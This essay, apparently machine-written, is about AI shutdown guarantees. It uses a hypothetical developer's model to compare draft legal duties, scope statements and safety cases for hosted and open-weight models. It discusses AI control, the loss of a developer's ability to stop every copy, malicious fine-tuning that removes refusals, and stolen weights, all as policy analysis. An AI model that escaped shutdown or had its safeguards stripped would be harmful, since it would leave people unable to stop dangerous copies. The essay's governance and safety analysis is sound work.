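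### False assurance

Thierer also warns that regulation can create "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies do only the legal minimum. Similarly, people who hear that a model has a kill switch may assume that someone can turn it off everywhere. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Frazier and Lisa Klaassen point out that it remains unclear what such switches would shut off, who would use them and when that would be justified. After Tarn's release, an official who relied on Alder's perfect score might delay warning hospitals about an attack because he thought the model was off.

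Dropping the duty would not remove that danger, because companies would still claim they could shut their models down, with less evidence to support the claim. The July incident also suggests that even large developers have not mastered the narrow task. OpenAI controlled the machines that ran its agents but did not begin stopping the agents until July 19. A required drill that began with a realistic alert might have exposed that weakness beforehand, though one that only timed the stop command would not have.

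Thierer's version is harder to answer. Once a law specifies a test, companies will prepare for that test, and a developer could list 500 service copies while its researchers run others that are not on the list. Unannounced drills and an outside check of the inventory would make this more difficult. They would also cost more, which strengthens the incentive to stop hosting, though probably not by much for a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

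## How to state the limit in law and in safety claims

A shutdown guarantee in a law or safety claim needs a scope statement, which lists the copies the guarantee covers and those it does not. Without one, Alder's engineers may take "Tarn can be shut down" to mean 500 copies, while a hospital administrator takes it to mean every copy in the world. The statement can fit on a page, but it should be specific enough for an outsider to prove it wrong.

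### What a scope statement contains

Alder's statement might have read like this on the day after its drill:

| Item | Alder's entry |
|---|---|
| Model and versions | Tarn 1.0 and 1.1, including compressed versions, as used by customers and staff |
| Holders covered | Alder and its contracted cloud company |
| Derivatives covered | Every fine-tune or merge of Tarn that Alder or the cloud company runs for Alder's service |
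| Distilled models | None; Alder's own small model, trained on Tarn's answers, has a separate statement |
| Time to stop | Four minutes from the order to the last copy |
| Last test | June 9, a weekday morning, announced in advance; 500 copies, checked again after 24 hours |
| Known copies outside the guarantee | One licensed hospital group; 20,000 downloads in the first month and an unknown number of further copies |
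| Events that void it | A new host, a change to the control software, an unlisted copy, evidence of theft |

The entry on holders matters most. Alder could add the hospital group by giving itself a right in the licence to order a stop, but it should first run a drill that includes the hospital's servers, because a contractual right doesn't show how fast anyone would act on it. The entry on derivatives depends on who runs a version, regardless of what it cost to make. This avoids the gap in SB 1047, whose $10 million condition seemed to leave out cheap fine-tunes.

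The date and conditions let readers judge how far the result still applies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers repeat the affected safety tests after any material change to a model's training, architecture, tools or form of release. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. Repeating a shutdown test after the same kinds of change would also make sense, though changes to the control system matter at least as much as changes to the model.

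Theft is the hardest event to handle, because a developer may not notice it. Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A statement that reports no known theft should therefore explain how the developer looked for one. Alder wrote its table in good faith, but the table is already incomplete because it leaves out the intruder's copy.

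After the weights are published, the guarantee still covers Alder's own copies, but stopping those copies no longer shows that Tarn has stopped running. A statement written before release should say that it will need to be replaced on the day the weights are published.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes the June order to Anthropic, which concerned access rather than machines, so the statement should also define "stop".

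### A definition to start from

The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal statute by the AI policy writer Dean Ball (2025), defines "distribution mode" as how a developer or other party provides a model. It lists four modes: open-weights release, open-source release (which adds the code and training data), hosted inference and on-device distribution. In lawsuits over harm, courts would consider the distribution mode and whether anyone had "material control". Neither factor would create a presumption for or against liability.

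Ball's draft would require developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research in the previous three years to publish a safety framework, including whether and how they could promptly shut down "hosted copies". That phrase is clearer than SB 1047's "controlled", but it doesn't specify who must be hosting the copy. If another company downloads Tarn and sells access to it, that company's copy is also hosted. Because the draft would require disclosure but not shutdown, Alder could answer that it can't shut that copy down.

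A shutdown duty based on these definitions would need two changes. First, it should apply to copies rather than to models, because one model can have several distribution modes at once. Tarn, for example, is both hosted and open-weight. A stolen copy has no distribution mode, because nobody "provided" it.

Second, Ball's "material control" requires both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct a system. A thief who runs Tarn at home has the ability without the authority, so nobody has material control of that copy. Ball's definition may work in a lawsuit, where a court can consider other facts, but a shutdown duty needs a looser test, such as whether Alder runs the machine or can give orders to whoever does.

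### Four ways to draft the duty

The sample clauses below assume that the law has already defined a "covered model", for instance by the computation used in training.

#### A duty based on control

> A developer shall be able to stop, within 30 minutes of a decision or lawful order, every copy of a covered model or its derivatives that the developer runs or has a right to order stopped. Any contract for running copies in the developer's service shall include the right to order those copies stopped. The developer shall test this ability twice a year, once without warning its staff, and publish a scope statement.

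A regulator could enforce this by choosing the day of a drill, watching the drill, and comparing the developer's inventory with its cloud bills. The second sentence closes the gap in SB 1047 that might have let Alder avoid the duty by leaving the right out of its contracts.

An alternative is to write "to the extent that". According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 text of SB 53 required incident-response procedures "to the extent that the foundation model is controlled by the large developer". This wording allows for partial control, but "control" would still need a definition.

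The clause does not affect substitutes or copies that others hold. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2, came out around the time of the June order, though nobody had shown that they matched Mythos.

Critics object to this kind of duty for opposite reasons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, thinks requiring a kill switch is obviously good but complains that open models get special treatment for being unsafe in precisely this way. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* opposes the switch altogether. The fear that a switch would cause doomsday is a stronger objection to a remote stop in every public copy than to this clause, which gives no outsider the means to stop a model and requires little more than a competent operator needs anyway.

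#### Control plus duties on hosts

> A company that rents out computing power, or runs models for others, shall be able to stop a customer's use of a specified model within 24 hours of a court order. A site that offers weights for download shall remove the specified file and all exact duplicates on such an order. The customer or uploader may contest the order within seven days.

This would be in addition to the first clause, and it could reach the start-up's rented machines, which Alder cannot stop. Tse and colleagues describe download platforms and the companies that deploy a model as the main remaining means of control after release. Removing files can help even when some copies remain. Bengio and colleagues consider removal a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though determined ones can find another copy.

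A court could enforce the clause against any company with an office in its jurisdiction, but not against the hobbyist or a foreign host. It would need a separate order to cover altered versions of a file.

Hosts would probably object to cutting off paying customers based on someone else's accusation. Requiring a court order would answer much of that objection but delay the shutdown. GitHub and Hugging Face opposed even California's milder duty to revoke licences, so they would probably oppose this duty too.

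#### A duty based on descent

> A developer shall be able to stop every copy of a covered model, and every model containing weights copied or adapted from it, whoever holds them.

A regulator could often show that a file descends from Tarn, but no developer could comply with the clause after publishing a model's weights, so the clause would in effect ban open release. A legislature that wants such a ban should state it explicitly, because courts and companies might otherwise argue for years about whether it intended one. The clause also does not cover Heron, which has none of Tarn's weights.

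The companies with the most to lose would object. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face favour open weights, while Anthropic and OpenAI favour closed frontier models. Fairness is also a problem, since Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear who should be responsible for a model that someone else has modified. Ball would treat anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the resulting version. That seems right for a shutdown duty, because that person usually has access to a copy.

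Descent is more useful for deciding who should receive a warning:

> A developer that learns of a serious danger in a covered model shall, within 72 hours, publish a warning and send it to every holder of that model or a derivative whom it can identify.

Alder could do this. The hospital group would hear within three days, and the start-up would too if Alder had traced Tarn Legal back to Tarn.

#### A decision before release

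> A developer shall not give the weights of a covered model to anyone it cannot order to stop using them unless it has (a) tested versions that it fine-tuned to cause the harms listed in this Act, (b) concluded in writing that the risk is acceptable even if nobody can ever stop a copy, and (c) sent that conclusion and the evidence for it to the regulator 30 days before release.

This clause applies while one known company can still stop every copy, provided none has leaked. A court can block a planned release but can't recall a model after release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that irreversibility makes every step before release more important. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists pre-release testing for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, as a research priority.

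The clause doesn't help with stolen weights, foreign developers or dangers that nobody foresees. In Alder's case the proviso about leaks had already failed, because the intruder took Tarn's weights before Alder published them. A regulator would have believed it was deciding whether any outsider should have the model, when one already did.

Opponents can cite NTIA, which concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. That conclusion was provisional, since NTIA also recommended building the capacity to monitor models and act as they improved, and models have improved a great deal since. Ben Brooks, a former head of public policy at Stability AI, worries on a Lawfare podcast that China may use open-weight models to make other countries dependent on Chinese industry. Restricting US releases could make that easier.

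*Governing AI R&D* (2025) warns that a system of government approval may also raise questions of procedural due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures when the state takes something away. The sample clause reduces this legal risk by leaving the decision with the developer. That lets an optimistic developer approve itself, though a regulator with 30 days' notice could at least go to court.

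#### Which copies each draft reaches

| Copy | Control | Control plus hosts | Descent | Decision before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's 500 copies | Alder must be able to stop them | Alder must be able to stop them | Alder must be able to stop them | No duty to stop them |
| The start-up's fine-tune on rented machines | Not covered, unless it is itself a covered model | Its host must stop it on a court order | Alder must be able to stop it, but can't | Exists only if Alder was allowed to publish |
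| The hobbyist's merge at home | Not covered | Not covered | Alder must be able to stop it, but can't | Exists only if Alder was allowed to publish |
| The thief's copy | Not covered | A host must stop it if a court identifies it | Alder must be able to stop it, but can't | Not prevented |
| Heron | Only if it is a covered model | Its host must stop it on a court order | Not covered | Not prevented |

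The first and last drafts work best together, because they cover different periods and neither requires a developer to do the impossible. Adding duties on hosts would help with large-scale use. Descent is still useful for warnings and for identifying files in a court order, but it is a poor basis for a duty to stop.

### A short safety case for a hosted model

A company can also state the limit in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes the usual method, in which developers start with a broad claim and break it into smaller claims they can test.

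Consider Tarn before the hospital licence, the theft and the release. Alder's main claim might be that the hosted service is safe enough for public use because Alder would notice serious misuse and stop every copy before a catastrophe. It depends on five smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Alder knows where every copy is | An inventory that matches the cloud bills, and logs of who has opened the weights files | An unlisted copy, or signs that someone copied the weights |
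| Alder would notice serious misuse within 48 hours | Drills in which a test team secretly misuses the service | A drill that the monitors miss |
| Managers would decide within six hours | Records of drills at night and at weekends | A real alert that staff dismissed |
| Every copy would then stop within four minutes | Twenty complete drills in a row | A surviving copy, or an agent that can reach the controls |
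| A user would need at least ten days of Tarn's help to cause the harm | Trials in which experts attempt harmless versions of the same work | A faster trial, or another tool that shortens the work |

The argument connecting these claims is about time. If *n* is the time to notice, *d* the time to decide, *s* the time to stop and *M* the time a malicious user needs, Alder must show that

*n* + *d* + *s* < *M*

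Here the left side is the sum of 48 hours, six hours and four minutes, or about 54 hours, and the right side is 240 hours. The four-minute stop is about 0.1 per cent of the response time, so making it faster would hardly strengthen the case. Noticing misuse sooner would help far more. The roughly eleven days that OpenAI needed in July would already exceed Alder's ten-day margin.

The figure for *M* is the weakest, because it depends on how well the trials represent a real attack. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* uses a reaction time of one month, an arbitrary placeholder for a developer's conservative estimate of the time it needs to notice a growing risk and change its deployment. A developer that needed a month to react would need a much larger margin than Alder has.

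The case also assumes that a user could not switch to an equally capable open-weight model on day three. If one were available, Alder could still argue that Tarn had added little to the danger, but that is a separate argument that needs its own evidence.

### What fails after release

The first claim fails as soon as Alder publishes the weights, because Alder no longer knows where every copy is. The second fails too, because Alder can't see what people do with their own copies. Tse and colleagues suggest monitoring indirect signs, such as abuse of similar hosted models and the behaviour of publicly hosted derivatives. These might reveal a new kind of misuse, but they would rarely identify the person responsible.

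The third and fourth claims remain true of Alder's own copies, but they no longer support the main claim. For a downloaded copy, *s* has no upper limit, so no value of *M* is large enough, and someone who needs ten days of Tarn's help can take ten months.

Casper and colleagues note that filters running outside the model also fail. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) found a similar gap in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, then in draft. The code's commitments on securing unreleased weights and monitoring models on the market did not address the risks of weights that were already public.

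Alder therefore needs a different main claim, that Tarn is safe enough to publish even if nobody ever stops a copy. To support it, Alder would have to show how dangerous Tarn becomes after a capable attacker has fine-tuned it, and how much the fine-tuned model adds to what people can already get elsewhere. Alder would also need some reason to think these findings will hold for years, because the safety case has to last as long as people keep using the copies. A hosted model's safety case only has to last until the next review, when the developer can still close the service.

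### OpenAI's case for gpt-oss

OpenAI made this kind of argument when it published two open-weight models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the models for harm, and that OpenAI would be unable "to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access". In an official report, Bengio and colleagues likewise write that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), says nearly the same. Both editions add that a developer can't ensure that existing copies receive its safety updates.

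In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b. They acted as an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They then trained one version on biology with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

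They compared both versions with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" danger threshold. In biology, a High model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology version scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and below it on the others. The hacking version scored below o3 throughout, and neither model could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even this training had not brought gpt-oss-120b to the High level.

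OpenAI also asked outside experts to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked highly urgent. That is a fairly serious review for a company's own release decision, though OpenAI chose which advice to follow.

This is much better evidence for an open release than a test of how often the published model refuses requests, because an attacker would remove the refusals first. It still has gaps, several of which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Their training sets were small, their software tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the dangerous biology texts that OpenAI filtered out of the original training data. They also used the methods of mid-2025, and an attacker can now combine the same weights with newer tools. If OpenAI repeated the study today and got a worse result, it could warn people but could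 not withdraw the model.

OpenAI also argued that publishing gpt-oss-120b would add little risk because, on most biology tests, some existing open-weight model already scored at or near its level. The researchers had not fine-tuned those other models for harm, so the comparison probably overstated the risk that gpt-oss-120b would add.

Comparisons of this kind become less reassuring when every developer uses them. If each of ten releases were 5 per cent more dangerous than the last, each would look like a small step, but the tenth would be about 63 per cent more dangerous than the model before the first. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend weighing absolute risk as well. For a model that nobody can stop, absolute risk seems to matter more. They also warn that if progress continues, even small open models may reach the High level. A developer could not then use the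 same argument to justify publishing.

### A safety policy for open release

Tse and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a whole safety policy. Their framework accompanies a general one for frontier models. They identify which of the general rules assume that a developer can restrict access, monitor use or reverse a release, and they either replace those rules or move the precautions to an earlier stage.

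Their main change is to lower the danger threshold for open release. A developer should assess what a well-resourced attacker could extract from the weights, because one skilled team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. The framework then sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer may publish the weights, because the risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously fine-tuned versions.
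- **Yellow:** the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by giving access to vetted researchers or hosting the model while it considers publication.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release. If a model turns out to be red only after publication, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem.

The framework gives Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as its example of a staged release. Selected security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access, including through its API, and published the weights last. This order helps with shutdown because Z.AI could have closed access at any stage before the last. It did not remove the risk, since Epoch AI reported the model's attacks on Firefox only after the weights were public.

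The framework gives no figure for how much lower the threshold should be, which leaves much of that decision to developers that want to publish their weights, such as Z.AI. It also lets the threshold depend on how well the "receiving society" can absorb harm. That makes sense for a service in one country, but people can download weights anywhere, so the threshold should also account for the least prepared places.

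The framework also leaves out loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse. Publishing the weights may not make the models behave any worse, but it removes one of the defences against such a system, the developer's ability to stop every copy. A policy for open release should at least explain what would replace that defence.

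### Rewriting an overbroad claim

"We can shut the model down at any time" is the sort of sentence that companies put in a press release. "We" leaves out the cloud company that has to cooperate, and "the model" seems to include copies on strangers' computers. "At any time" promises more than any number of drills can show. If Alder had tested Tarn while it was still only a hosted model, it could have written this instead:

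> Alder can stop every copy of Tarn that it runs or that its cloud company runs for it. In our last drill, on March 9, all 500 copies stopped within four minutes of the order, and none restarted within a day. We have searched our access logs and found no sign that anyone else has the weights, but we can't rule out an undetected theft. Stopping Tarn would not stop other models trained on its answers. We will revise this statement if we change our hosts or control software, share the weights or find evidence of theft.

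After publication, the statement has to begin with the smaller claim and explain what it leaves out:

> Alder can stop the copies of Tarn in its own service. In our last drill, on June 9, all 500 copies stopped within four minutes of the order, and none restarted within a day. We published Tarn's weights in May, and people downloaded them 20,000 times in the first month. We cannot stop, update or count those copies, and closing our service would leave them running. A hospital group also runs Tarn on its own servers, which we cannot switch off. When we decided to publish the weights, we assumed that nobody could ever withdraw Tarn. Our release report gives the evidence for that decision.

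Alder can write the last sentence only if it made the decision that way. If it published Tarn while relying on a later shutdown, rewording can't fix the safety case, and Alder should say that the case no longer holds.

Where space is short, Alder could write, "We can stop our own copies of Tarn, but not copies that other people hold." A company that publishes weights but runs no service could accurately say only, "We cannot shut this model down."
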